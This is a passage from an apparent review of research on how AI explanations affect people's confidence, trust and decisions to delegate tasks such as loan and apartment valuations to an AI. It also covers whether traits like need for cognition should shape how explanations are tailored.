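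Participants in the stock experiment knew what they had told the researchers, but Rahman and colleagues warn that commercial systems may infer users' personal characteristics without telling them, and may get those characteristics wrong. Some systems already store a lot of personal information. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT and save "financial memories", which ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers.

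A wrong guess can also be hard to correct, because the system's choices affect the information it collects next. Suppose the officer skips most explanations during a busy week, so the system labels her as low in need for cognition and starts showing her only the one-sentence explanation. She now has less detail to open, so her record seems to confirm the label.

The driving simulator's system had some protection against this because it chose formats at random, so a format with a bad record still came up occasionally and could do better. The exercise policy had no such protection because it always picked the kind of help with the highest estimated value and never revised its estimates. When a language model is prompted with a wrong description of the user, the user might notice only if the error shows in the text, as it did in the greeting to the supposed COBOL enthusiast.

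Conati and colleagues think the user should always have the final say, but they still want the system to make suggestions, because people often don't want to adjust software themselves or don't know how. The system could show the loan officer what it has inferred about her and let her correct or delete it, since her correction would be better evidence about her than another week of click data.

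## How explanations change the decision to delegate

Suppose the loan officer wants as many correct decisions as possible and doesn't mind who makes them. She should delegate a file whenever the AI is more likely than she is to get it right. She knows neither probability, so she has to go by her own estimates:

$$\text{delegate if } \hat{p}_{\text{AI}} > \hat{p}_{\text{self}}$$

Here $\hat{p}_{\text{AI}}$ is the chance she gives the AI of being right on this file, and $\hat{p}_{\text{self}}$ is the chance she gives herself.

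Suppose a user is right on 65% of files of a certain kind but believes she is right on 80%, and correctly believes that the AI is right on 75%. She keeps these files, so accuracy on them is 10 percentage points lower than if she delegated them. An explanation could lead her to delegate them by lowering her confidence in herself below 75% or by raising her estimate of the AI's accuracy above 80%. But the second change would make her overestimate the AI, so she would also delegate files on which she is right 78% of the time, which she should keep.

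The rule treats every mistake as equally serious, a simplification that matters once risk tolerance is considered. It also assumes she can compare herself with the AI case by case. *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024) points out that this is hard because the two have different information. The AI's training data reflect a whole population of past cases, while a person may have facts about this case that the AI never received.

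People may also want to keep control for its own sake. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, note that people often prefer to decide for themselves despite the documented benefits of algorithms. In two laboratory experiments, on hiring and on forecasting, they measured willingness to delegate to an AI and to another person separately, because some of the reluctance may have nothing to do with machines. We can add this to the rule as a margin $k$, the advantage the AI must have before she gives up the decision:

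$$\text{delegate if } \hat{p}_{\text{AI}} - \hat{p}_{\text{self}} > k$$

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how well such estimates predict delegation when people get no explanation. In the study, 240 American adults checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images. For each of ten items per task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. The study fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for images.

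People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. The evidence on self-confidence is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that confident people delegated less than others with the same beliefs about the AI, but its introduction says that confidence didn't predict delegation once the analysis accounted for those beliefs.

People also changed their opinions of the AI only about half as much as the evidence justified, and they carried those opinions from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task rating the AI 10 points higher started the next one rating it 3 to 4 points higher, although its accuracy on grammar did not predict its accuracy on images. Explanations might correct these errors, but the best experiments on explanations and delegation found that they changed how people saw themselves more than how people saw the AI.

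### Apartment prices

*Knowing (Not) to Know*, which von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) published online in December 2025, reports two experiments. In Study 1, 149 German real estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price, and the ten best agents each won €50. The experiment went as follows:

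1. Each agent saw three example apartments with the AI's predictions, but not the real prices. A randomly chosen group also saw explanations of how the AI worked.
2. The agents estimated how often they would be right and how often the AI would be.
3. They decided, for each of the four apartments, whether to delegate it.
4. They priced all four apartments themselves, including those they had delegated.

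The explanations were mainly global. For each feature, a SHAP chart showed how its values affected the AI's predictions. More living space raised the predicted price. The chart for construction year was U-shaped because very old and very new buildings raised the predicted price, while those from the 1960s lowered it. The agents also saw the SHAP contributions for the three examples, but got no explanation for the apartments they had to decide on.

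This was delegation in the strict sense, because the agents couldn't see the AI's prediction when they decided and couldn't take an apartment back. They priced the apartments they kept without help. They also had to price the ones they delegated, although those answers didn't count, so delegating saved no time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
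| How often agents expected to be right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| How often agents were right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| How often agents expected the AI to be right | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Average error on apartments they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on apartments they delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The changes in delegation, confidence, errors on the apartments agents kept, and overall errors were statistically significant. The agents' own success rate didn't reliably improve (p = 0.22). Their opinion of the AI didn't reliably change either (p = 0.21), but a study of this size could easily miss a real rise of five points. The gap used in the delegation rule, between the agents' rating of the AI and their rating of themselves, grew from 9.6 to 25 points. About two-thirds of that growth came from lower confidence in themselves, and the rest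 from the uncertain rise in their opinion of the AI.

More frequent delegation explains only part of the reduction in error. If the agents with explanations had delegated 54% of the apartments but had the same average errors on kept and delegated apartments as the other group, their overall error would have been about €290,000. It was about €184,000, so most of the improvement seems to have come from choosing better which apartments to delegate. But a few badly mispriced apartments could strongly affect these averages.

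To check whether the agents had learned to price apartments better, the researchers made them decide whether to delegate one of the four apartments before seeing its features. If the explanations had taught them about prices, they should have done better on these apartments too. They didn't (p = 0.993), although the test is rough because it covers only the 77 apartments that agents kept. The explanations also didn't help agents guess what the AI would predict, so by that measure they delegated better without understanding the AI better.

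The agents still delegated far too little. The AI's average error on all the apartments was €113,524, compared with €183,929 for agents and AI together with explanations. Assigning each apartment to whoever would price it better would have cut the error to €92,450. An agent who was right about one time in eight had little reason to keep any apartments, and telling agents to delegate every one would have worked better than showing them the charts.

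A bank might get a similar result more cheaply by showing the loan officer her own track record next to the AI's, though neither experiment tested this. In Study 1, the researchers withheld the AI's accuracy to see how the explanations alone would affect people's beliefs.

### How much of the effect ran through self-confidence

To find out why the agents delegated more, the researchers used a mediation analysis. This splits an effect into the part that runs through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't:

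$$\text{total effect} = a \times b + \text{the rest}$$

Their intermediate variable was overconfidence, which is how often an agent expected to be right minus how often the agent was right. Here $a$ is how much the explanations changed overconfidence, and $b$ is how much each point of overconfidence changed delegation. After adjusting for factors such as age and experience, they estimated that explanations cut overconfidence by 14.1 points and that each point removed raised delegation by about 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives about 4 points of the 20.5-point total effect estimated in the same analysis. Calculated from the unrounded estimates, the share is about 23%, with a plausible range from 8% to 38%.

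So most of the extra delegation in Study 1 came about in some other way, partly through trust. Explanations raised the agents' trust in the AI by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and this increase accounted for about 31% of the extra delegation. The two shares may overlap, so we can't add them up. The increase in trust suggests that explanations changed more than how the agents saw themselves.

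Lower overconfidence explained participants' wiser delegation better than trust did. It accounted for about 38% of the improvement on the apartments they didn't delegate, though the range was very wide, from 21% to 133%. Trust didn't account for any improvement in how well they divided the work. We would expect this if trust makes people delegate more of everything, while a more accurate view of their own ability helps them choose which cases to delegate.

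All these shares depend on assumptions, because the researchers could randomize who saw explanations but not whose confidence fell. The agents who lost confidence may have differed from the others in ways that also affected what they delegated.

### Loans that people judge well and badly

For Study 2, the researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, and kept 152 after excluding those who weren't paying attention. In a task close to the loan officer's, participants predicted whether borrowers had repaid real loans, using six facts such as income, job title and the purpose of the loan. They made 30 delegation decisions under the same rules as before, but this time rated their confidence on every loan.

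Explanations raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1%. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66%, which is less than one extra correct prediction in 30. Overconfidence fell from 11.8 points to 4.2, and people's opinion of the AI hardly changed (69.7% without explanations, 68.8% with).

In this study, changes in confidence accounted for about 104% of the extra delegation and 57% of the gain in accuracy. A share above 100% means that the estimated effect of everything else was slightly negative. The share may be much higher than in Study 1 because this study measured confidence for each loan, much closer to the decision itself. But asking people how confident they are about each loan may also prompt them to delegate based on their confidence, which a busy loan officer might not do.

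Rating each loan let the researchers check whether people lost confidence on the loans where they should have. A separate group had already judged the loans without AI, so the researchers knew which ones people tend to get right.

| | Loans people judge badly | Loans people judge well |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 46.2% | 80.5% |
| Confidence without explanations | 67.5% | 69.8% |
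| Confidence with explanations | 61.0% | 66.2% |

Without explanations, people were almost equally confident about the loans they judge well and the loans they judge badly, although their accuracy differed by more than 34 points. Explanations widened the gap in confidence from 2.3 points to 5.2. The wider gap helped, and explanations clearly increased delegation only for the loans people judge badly. But people were already underconfident about the loans they judge well, and explanations lowered that confidence further.

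An earlier version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes this as a possible downside of correcting overconfidence. The published paper warns that some experts may delegate work they are well suited to.

### When the AI's logic differs from the person's

The loan officer began to doubt her judgement of new clients after she saw the AI give weight to something she ignored. In theory, an explanation could also make people more confident if its charts match how they already think.

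In Study 2, participants rated from 1 to 7 how similar the AI's approach was to their own. The researchers split those who had seen explanations into two groups, one with ratings above 5 and one with ratings of 5 or below, and compared each group with all the participants who had seen no explanations. Confidence fell only in the lower-rating group, and it fell most on the loans that people judge badly. In the higher-rating group, it barely changed, apart from a small and uncertain rise on the loans that people judge well.

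This is a plausible account of why explanations work, but the evidence for it is the weakest in the paper. Participants rated the similarity after seeing the charts, so they weren't randomly assigned to the high- and low-similarity groups. If confident people tend to assume that any sensible system reasons as they do, the people who saw little similarity would be less confident than average even if the charts had no effect on them. The researchers suggest varying the disagreement directly in a future experiment.

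In the working paper *Please take over*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) also found that real estate agents delegated more apartment valuations when they could see how the AI worked. Agents with a lot of domain knowledge were generally more inclined to delegate when they got explanations, and put in less effort. Agents with little knowledge did this only when the explanations matched their existing beliefs about apartment prices.

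The paper shares three authors with *Knowing (Not) to Know*, and both papers study real estate agents who choose whether to delegate apartment valuations. They probably describe the same experiment, though how far they overlap is uncertain. It is safer to count them as one piece of evidence that explanations increase delegation among real estate agents. If the sample is the same, the differences between agents are also based on small groups of about 19, because the 149 people are divided by explanation, knowledge and agreement.

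Less knowledgeable agents delegated more when the AI confirmed their views, while finance workers lost confidence when it contradicted them. These results seem to conflict, but both could be true if agreement makes people trust the AI and disagreement makes them doubt themselves, since either would lead to more delegation. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, an explanation could increase delegation almost regardless of what it contains.

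### When transparency makes bad advice more convincing

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied how experts decide whether to let an AI answer a question for them and, separately, whether to adopt an answer it has already given. In the second case, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%.

Explanations of individual answers can also do harm. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people gave up a correct judgement to follow a wrong recommendation, which it calls a negative consultation. The 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's recommendation. Of these participants, 102 also saw a local SHAP explanation with each recommendation. The AI was originally 98% accurate,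 but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

People made about one harmful switch each, on average, and 0.6 helpful ones. Those who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes went with more harmful switches. Among people with the same attitudes, though, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer. On the paper's scale, the three links add up like this:

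$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.211}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.217}_{\text{through responsibility}} = 0.173$$

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. They also made more helpful ones, to about the same degree (0.174), so they seem to have followed the AI more in general.

This is much stronger evidence about how transparent the AI seemed to people than about explanations. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but the correlation between getting explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the 12 cars, so someone who had kept switching to its answers might have called it competent and responsible to justify having done so. The AI was also right only half the time on a question with two possible answers,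 which is no better than chance, and few banks would use an AI that inaccurate.

The study also measured reliance, since participants always made the final decision themselves. Matschak and colleagues suggest that people who see an AI as transparent, competent and responsible may delegate whole tasks to it, but they didn't test that. If they are right, the delegation rule leaves out one motive, the wish to avoid blame.

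### Delegating and still checking

The real estate agents had to either hand an apartment over to the AI completely or do without it. At work, people can often let the AI do a task and then check the result. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) included this option in a study from October 2026. The participants were 56 students in Milan, most of them in computer science. Each watched seven short videos, answered a question about the order of events in each, and inspected an answer presented as the AI's. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 4 and chose how they would use it on a similar video.

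Students chose to use the AI and verify its output in 58.7% of cases, to reject it in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%. A student who trusted the AI more than usual on one video was much more willing to delegate the next one. Even in the 64 cases with the highest possible trust rating, students chose to verify 37 times and to delegate fully 27 times.

Half the students also got an editable graph of the people, objects and actions in the video. All 28 of them explored it, and 16 changed something. The students with graphs were more willing to delegate, with odds about 81 times as high as the others'. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a range of 21 to 313. The graphs didn't reliably bring people's delegation into line with their trust. Even if they had, the decisions might not have been better, because someone who trusts a faulty AI and delegates to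 it is also acting in line with their trust.

The study has other serious limits. The students stated an intention about a future video, with nothing at stake, after they had seen an answer. The researchers mostly assigned each new student to the smallest group rather than at random, and the groups saw different mixtures of AI answers, correct answers and deliberate errors. Willingness to delegate also rose slightly with each video, although trust didn't. The students may have been getting used to the system or getting tired.

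Chiatti and colleagues propose that future studies record a "delegation trace" of what people do while they work. The trace would cover how much of the task a person hands over, what they check afterwards, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. For the loan officer, it might show that she let the AI assess an applicant, opened the account history, noticed a missing salary payment and reversed the refusal. Simply counting delegated files would put her in the same category as a colleague who never checked the AI's work. The researchers haven't tested the method yet, but a trace would show whether explanations help people catch mistakes after they delegate.

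### What a trait would have to change

Cognitive style or risk tolerance would matter here only if it changed how an explanation affects one of the quantities in the delegation rule. Need for cognition, for example, might affect how closely the loan officer studies the charts, and so whether she notices that the AI's logic differs from hers. Another trait might affect how much her trust rises when she gets any explanation at all, or how large an advantage she demands before giving up control.

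A trait could also moderate the effect on delegation by changing people's initial confidence. Suppose two officers both think the AI is right 75% of the time, but one expects to be right on 78% of files and the other on 95%. An explanation lowers each officer's confidence by 10 points, to 68% and 85%. If each delegates whenever they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are, only the less confident officer starts to delegate. Any trait that goes with high confidence would then appear to weaken the explanation's effect, although the explanation lowered both officers' confidence equally.

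A designer could not tell from either officer's trait score what to do about it. If the officer at 85% confidence is right on 65% of files, she needs a stronger correction, but if she is right on 95%, the explanation has already done harm. The system would need a measure of how often she is right, which a bank can estimate better from her past files than from a personality questionnaire. A trait score would help only if officers with the same record and confidence still needed different explanations.

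Von Zahn and colleagues measured the real estate agents' risk aversion, but their main analysis used it only as a control. It did not include the interaction term that would show whether explanations affect cautious agents differently. The closest thing to such a test is Bauer and colleagues' comparison of agents with more and less domain knowledge, but agents can acquire knowledge, and it is neither a cognitive style nor an attitude to risk.

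## Need for cognition and other thinking styles

Most research on thinking styles and AI explanations has dealt with need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. A few early studies seemed to justify tailoring explanations to this trait, but later tests mostly found no difference. People high in need for cognition might be expected to want more detailed explanations and make better use of them, but the early results did not always fit that expectation.

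The studies in this section asked people which explanations they liked, how confident they felt or which decision they would make. Participants always made the final choice themselves, so none of the studies measured delegation.

### Which explanations people prefer

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues had people choose between pairs of explanations that differed in format, length (three factors or six) and how specific they were. For example, an explanation of an online advert might mention a visit to "basketballnews.com" or, more generally, to sports websites. In the first experiment, 216 people judged explanations of adverts and of refused loans. In the second, 960 people judged explanations of approved or refused loans, for either a laptop or a house. Everyone also took the cognitive reflection test,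 the set of trick questions described earlier.

People with higher test scores more strongly preferred specific explanations of loan decisions. The table converts some of the paper's estimates into how often a typical person would choose the specific explanation over one that was otherwise the same.

| Decision | Score one standard deviation below average | Average score | One standard deviation above |
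|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refused (first experiment) | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Laptop loan approved | 65% | 73% | 79% |
| Mortgage approved | 56% | 72% | 84% |

The trait affects how strongly people prefer the specific explanation, but even those with low scores lean towards it, so a bank could give it to everyone. For adverts, the test score made no detectable difference.

How reflective people were also made no detectable difference to the length of explanation they preferred in the first experiment, although Ramon and colleagues had thought that more deliberate people might want more factors. On the same conversion, a typical person would choose six factors over three 72% of the time for a refused loan and 66% for an advert.

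These figures may understate the link with thinking style, because participants had to imagine being a fictional consumer, such as "Vero", and pick the explanation they would prefer in that role.

*Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) studied AI agents that act on goals and beliefs and can explain an action by either. For example, a robot making pancakes might explain opening a cupboard by its goal of mixing batter or by its belief that the bowl is inside. People with a holistic style, who tend to take in a situation as a whole, preferred explanations based on goals, while people with an analytic style preferred explanations based on beliefs.

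But gender, religious beliefs, education and political affiliation were also linked to people's preferences. A system that used only thinking style would miss these other traits, and few people would want their bank to collect data on them. It would be easier to offer both kinds of explanation and let people choose.

### Whether need for cognition changes the best level of detail

Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) tested layered explanations in *Is More Always Better?*. Their system recommended tweets to researchers and students based on their publications. The basic explanation highlighted the user's interests in the tweet and gave a similarity score. One click opened a chart comparing each interest with each keyword in the tweet, and another opened a diagram of the steps in the algorithm. All 31 participants rated all three levels.

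The effect of an explanation's level of detail on satisfaction depended on need for cognition (p = 0.033). People low in need for cognition were more satisfied with the basic explanation. People high in it became more satisfied at the middle level but were least satisfied with the most detailed explanation.

Their comments suggest why. Of the 15 comments criticising the most detailed explanation, 12 came from people high in need for cognition. They complained that the text was too small to read and that the diagram was the same for every tweet. They had expected it to show their own data, but it used made-up example values. They may well have wanted more detail but been disappointed by this version of it.

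The statistical evidence is also weak. Chatti and colleagues ran 42 tests, one for each pairing of six personal characteristics with seven outcomes. Six were significant, with p-values from 0.030 to 0.048, when about two would be expected by chance. None would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The reported effect of need for cognition was fairly large (f = 0.39, where 0.40 conventionally counts as large), but with 31 people only a large effect could have reached significance, so the estimate is probably too high.

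The comments do support letting users choose the level. Of the 26 people who commented on having several levels, 23 found the choice helpful. Some wanted different amounts of detail at different times. One person would look deeper "when something goes wrong", a need that depends more on the recommendation than on the reader's personality.

### Songs and cameras

Two papers from 2019 have almost the same title and share two authors. In the larger study, *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Millecamp, Naveed and colleagues (2019) asked 291 people to choose a song or a digital camera from a list of recommendations. The lists were fixed, so the quality of the recommendations never changed. Everyone used one version with explanations and one without. The explanations showed how well an item matched the user's stated preferences, what similar users liked, or a mixture of the two.

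Participants rated how well each version supported their decision, how satisfied they were with their choice and how good the recommendations seemed. Need for cognition changed the effect of the explanations on these ratings for songs (p = 0.009) but not for cameras (p = 0.65). For songs, people high in need for cognition gave higher ratings to the explanation based on their own preferences. The pattern for the other two designs varied across the ratings.

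The researchers suggest that an expensive and unfamiliar purchase makes everyone think hard, whatever their usual style. If so, need for cognition should matter less for a loan officer than for someone choosing music. But they didn't test the difference between the results for songs and cameras, so it could be due to chance.

The test for songs has another problem. It used 99 parameters, but needed only six (two to compare the three designs, for each of three ratings) to find out whether the effect of the explanations rises or falls steadily with need for cognition. This suggests that the researchers treated almost every questionnaire score as a separate category. With 147 people spread across three designs and so many scores, most categories would have contained only one or two people. If so, the significant result shows that ratings differed in some way between small clusters of people,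 which is of little use to a designer deciding what to give someone with a high score.

### Confidence

The best-known finding in favour of tailoring comes from the smaller study, the playlist experiment with 71 people. In *To Explain or not to Explain*, Millecamp, Htun and colleagues had each person make two 15-song playlists, one with explanations available and one without. The explanations came in layers. A "Why?" button next to each song opened a chart comparing the song with the user's settings for qualities such as energy and tempo, and another button opened a plot comparing all the recommended songs.

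After creating each playlist, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I am confident about the playlist I have created." The effect of the explanations on this rating depended on need for cognition (χ² = 8.73, p = 0.003). The researchers divided participants by their need for cognition scores into four groups of about 18 people. People with low scores were more confident with explanations. The second-highest group was about equally confident either way, and the highest group was more confident without them.

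Millecamp and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition don't usually work out for themselves why a song suits them, so an explanation makes them more confident. People high in it have already worked this out and may find the explanation redundant. Three of them commented that the explanation button was unnecessary because the reasons were obvious. Another lost trust in the system after seeing how it worked, and called its choices "an arbitrary algorithmic decision".

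A reversal like this could justify tailoring, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the p-value of 0.003. The researchers tested about ten outcomes against at least five characteristics, or roughly 50 tests, and say they corrected for this. However, 0.003 is the uncorrected p-value for a χ² of 8.73. If the correction covered all 50 tests, the corrected value could be as high as 0.15.

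It's also unclear which group the explanations helped, since nobody judged the playlists. People played fewer songs per minute when they had explanations (p = 0.018). They may have found suitable songs faster, or trusted the charts when they should have listened to the songs.

A 2020 follow-up by the same group found that need for cognition made no difference to how people perceived the explanations, according to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. The researchers suggested that this was because the explanations were always on screen, while in the 2019 study people had to open them. On this account, the trait matters mainly when people have to make an effort to get an explanation.

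Millecamp and colleagues recommended personalising explanations, which requires a questionnaire. They also recommended letting users decide whether to see an explanation and how much detail it contains, which can be done without a questionnaire.

### Understanding

Few studies have examined whether thinking style changes what people learn from an explanation. In the playlist study, need for cognition didn't detectably change the effect of explanations on whether people felt they understood the recommendations. In the tweet study, it didn't detectably change which level of detail people found most helpful for understanding. Both studies relied on people's own ratings.

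Other researchers have measured learning with tests, but they tested knowledge of the task. According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI*, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina found in 2022 that people high in need for cognition learned more about nutrition when an AI gave them an explanation without a recommendation and left the decision to them. This gives some support to the natural guess. The study of the tutoring program described earlier reported no such difference in how much students learned.

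Learning about nutrition is different from learning how an AI judges food. Someone deciding whether to hand a task to the AI needs to know how it makes its judgments, and in particular where it tends to go wrong. None of these studies tested whether people with different thinking styles learned different things about the AI.

### Making people think before they accept advice

One way to reduce overreliance is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. For example, a system might hide its recommendation until the loan officer has made her own decision or asks to see it.

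In 2021, *To Trust or to Think* tested cognitive forcing measures with an AI that helped people reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. The measures helped people high in need for cognition more than people low in it. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI* found that people high in need for cognition liked and trusted these measures less than ordinary explanations, but generally did better at the task. People low in it found the task more demanding and the system more complex.

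This result was discouraging because the people who most needed a push to think seemed to benefit least from it. It also gave researchers reason to expect that need for cognition would affect reliance, at least in systems that demand some effort from the user.

### Two experiments that found no difference

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI* reports one of the larger experiments on the question. Federico Cau and Lucio Davide Spano asked 288 people to approve or refuse loans using 11 facts about each applicant. They assigned people to one of six versions of the task:

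- no AI
- an AI's prediction, with its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy
- the same information with three similar past applicants
- the same information with a SHAP chart
- the same information with an if-then rule
- the same information with three counterfactuals

Everyone practised on eight applications and saw the right answers, then judged eight more without feedback. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision. The researchers told them the AI was 83% accurate, but it was right on only five of the eight applications in each session.

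People high and low in need for cognition did about equally well. The estimated odds of a correct decision were 3% higher for the high group (p = 0.78). If the low group got 60% of decisions right, the plausible range for the high group would be about 56% to 65%. The two groups' ratings of the task's difficulty differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.47).

People with low and high need for cognition both said that the facts about the applicant had mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation. This was contrary to another of the researchers' predictions, that people low in need for cognition would give less weight to explanations than to the AI's prediction and confidence.

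This is good evidence that need for cognition makes little difference to how well people do this task. It is much weaker evidence about tailoring, because the researchers compared the two groups' overall accuracy and didn't test whether the trait changed the effect of each explanation.

The loan experiment always showed the explanations on screen, so it couldn't test the idea that need for cognition matters when people have to make an effort. In the experiment reported in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations* (Cau and Spano, 2025), participants screening job applicants had to ask for the AI's help if they wanted it, which made it possible to test this idea. The explanations covered the individual prediction, the data used to train the AI, the model's general behaviour, or a mixture of these.

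Again, accuracy and overreliance didn't differ significantly between people high and low in need for cognition, or between people high and low on two measures of curiosity. This counts against the idea that need for cognition starts to matter once people have to ask for help, although it doesn't rule out a small effect. No kind of explanation worked reliably better than the others.

### The one reversal in reliance

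In *The Explanation Scope Does Not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) then combined data from the loan and hiring experiments and found an effect not reported in either experiment alone. Across 242 people, they compared a SHAP-style chart for the individual applicant with what they call a model-centric explanation, such as a rule.

They first looked at cases where the AI was right. The AI's stated confidence had the clearest influence on people's decisions, with high confidence nearly tripling the odds of a correct decision (odds ratio 2.83). The kind of explanation mattered less, though a chart led to better decisions than a rule (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.03). They estimated that people with a rule and an unconfident AI decided correctly 49% of the time. This rose to 59% with a chart instead of a rule, 73% with a confident AI, and 81% with both.

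Since the AI was right in all these cases, a correct decision was one that agreed with it. Stated confidence can also mislead people. In the loan experiment, people followed the AI more often when it was confident, even though it was right on only two of those four applications, compared with three of the four where it wasn't confident.

In the second analysis, which covered cases where the AI was wrong and unconfident, the effect of the explanation depended on need for cognition (p = 0.041). The chart made people low in the trait less likely to copy the AI's mistake and people high in it more likely to. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details discourage the first group from copying blindly, while the second group thinks harder about the chart and persuades itself to agree.

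There are several reasons to doubt this, but if it is right, a bank should give the chart to officers low in need for cognition and withhold it from the others when the AI is unsure. That would support tailoring, and it concerns overreliance, which matters more than satisfaction.

The analysis used only 133 decisions. It estimated the interaction as an odds ratio of 5.16, with a plausible range from about 1.1 to 25, so the reversal could be very large or negligible. The chart's effect on the low group wasn't significant by itself (p = 0.10).

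The percentages the paper reports for how often people copied the AI's mistake are also hard to reconcile with those implied by its statistical model.

| Need for cognition | Rule or similar (text) | Chart (text) | Rule or similar (model, hiring task) | Chart (model, hiring task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 11% | 81% | 62% |
| High | 17% | 24% | 67% | 80% |

Both sets of figures show the same reversal. The figures in the text may include the loan task, where people might have copied fewer of the AI's mistakes, but the paper doesn't report how the two tasks differed. A designer couldn't tell from the paper whether overreliance was a minor problem or affected most decisions.

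The paper also describes need for cognition in three ways: as a median split, a continuous score, and a comparison of the two "tails" (people at either end of the scale). The researchers may have used the last. Each of the 146 loan participants should have judged one application on which the AI was wrong and unconfident, so including everyone would give at least 146 decisions, but the analysis has only 133. Leaving out people in the middle can make a difference between groups look larger than it would be among a bank's staff, most of whom aren't at either end.

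Finally, the two kinds of explanation were more alike than you would expect from their labels. In the loan task, the "model-centric" explanation was a rule the software had generated for the application on screen. The loan task therefore compared a chart with a rule about the same case, which provides little evidence about whether people need local or global explanations.

Cau and Spano call their analysis confirmatory because they specified the hypotheses in advance, but they tested them on data they had already collected and analysed for other purposes. The result needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone builds a system around it.

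Other direct tests haven't found a reversal. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI* cites a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people solved difficult mazes with an AI's help. The researchers found no evidence that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on overreliance. In the exercise experiments described earlier, the kind of help that worked best didn't reliably differ between people low and high in the trait.

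### Why the results conflict

Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. The playlist study found that explanations made some people more confident, and the loan experiment found that people high and low in need for cognition were about equally accurate. These findings are compatible because seeing a reason for a decision can make someone surer of it without changing what she decides.

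The many comparisons in these papers probably explain some of the rest. The table lists the four results in which need for cognition changed the effect of an explanation, along with the number of similar tests in each paper.

| Study | What need for cognition changed | p | Similar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playlists | Effect of explanations on confidence | 0.003 | About 50 |
| Tweets | Effect of detail on satisfaction | 0.033 | 42 |
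| Songs and cameras | Effect of explanation type on ratings | 0.009 | 2 |
| Loans and hiring, combined | Effect of explanation type on overreliance | 0.041 | 1 |

The first two results came from analyses that ran many tests. The third came from one of only two tests, but its analysis divided people too finely to reveal a trend. The fourth is based on 133 decisions. The first three also concern explanations in recommender systems and were published in the years that Wardatzky and colleagues reviewed, so the review's count may already include some of them.

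The four results don't agree on a direction either. In the playlist study, people high in need for cognition reacted badly to explanations. This may be because careful readers notice an explanation's flaws, which would also fit the complaints about the diagram in the tweet study. But it doesn't fit the combined analysis, where people high in need for cognition were the ones the chart misled when the AI was wrong. For songs, they rated one kind of explanation higher than other people did.

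Splitting people at the median makes the studies even harder to compare. The median need for cognition score was 3.05 out of 5 in the study of songs and cameras and 3.50 in the loan experiment, although the questionnaires had different lengths. Someone who averaged 3.3 would count as high in the first study and low in the second.

Researchers have also proposed that the conflict is real and depends on the task. Need for cognition would matter for easy choices like songs, where people can decide how hard to think, but not for loans or cameras, where everyone has to concentrate. This is plausible and fits the results from the loan and maze experiments, but not the combined analysis, which found its reversal in the same loan and hiring tasks that were supposed to be too demanding for need for cognition to matter. Nobody has yet tested the idea by giving the same people an easy and a hard version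 of one task.

There is somewhat better evidence that need for cognition matters when people have to ask for an explanation, but only for what they open. In the exercise experiments, people low in need for cognition pressed the help button much less often than people high in it. That supports the guess that a loan officer low in need for cognition would often stop at the first sentence. But the hiring experiment found no matching difference in accuracy or overreliance. If opening more of an explanation doesn't improve decisions, differences in who opens it may not matter much.

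A person's view of their own competence may be more useful than their thinking style. In the 2026 experiment on financial advice described earlier, Wolczynski and colleagues found that withholding some of the AI's advice affected people who considered themselves expert differently from those who didn't. Their hypothesis concerns perceived expertise, not need for cognition. They argue that experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, so receiving it less often makes them more willing to take it. The advice was equally good whether or not the AI sometimes withheld it, so its quality can't explain the difference. It would be easier for a bank to ask its officers how expert they feel about a type of loan than to measure their personality, and their answers could change as they gained experience.

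### How thinking style might affect delegation

The hiring experiment comes closest to delegation because participants decided whether to involve the AI, though they still had to choose the applicant themselves. Those who asked for its help were less confident in their decisions. Low confidence may have led them to ask, as the delegation rule described earlier would predict, but Cau and Spano suggest instead that looking for help may undermine a person's confidence.

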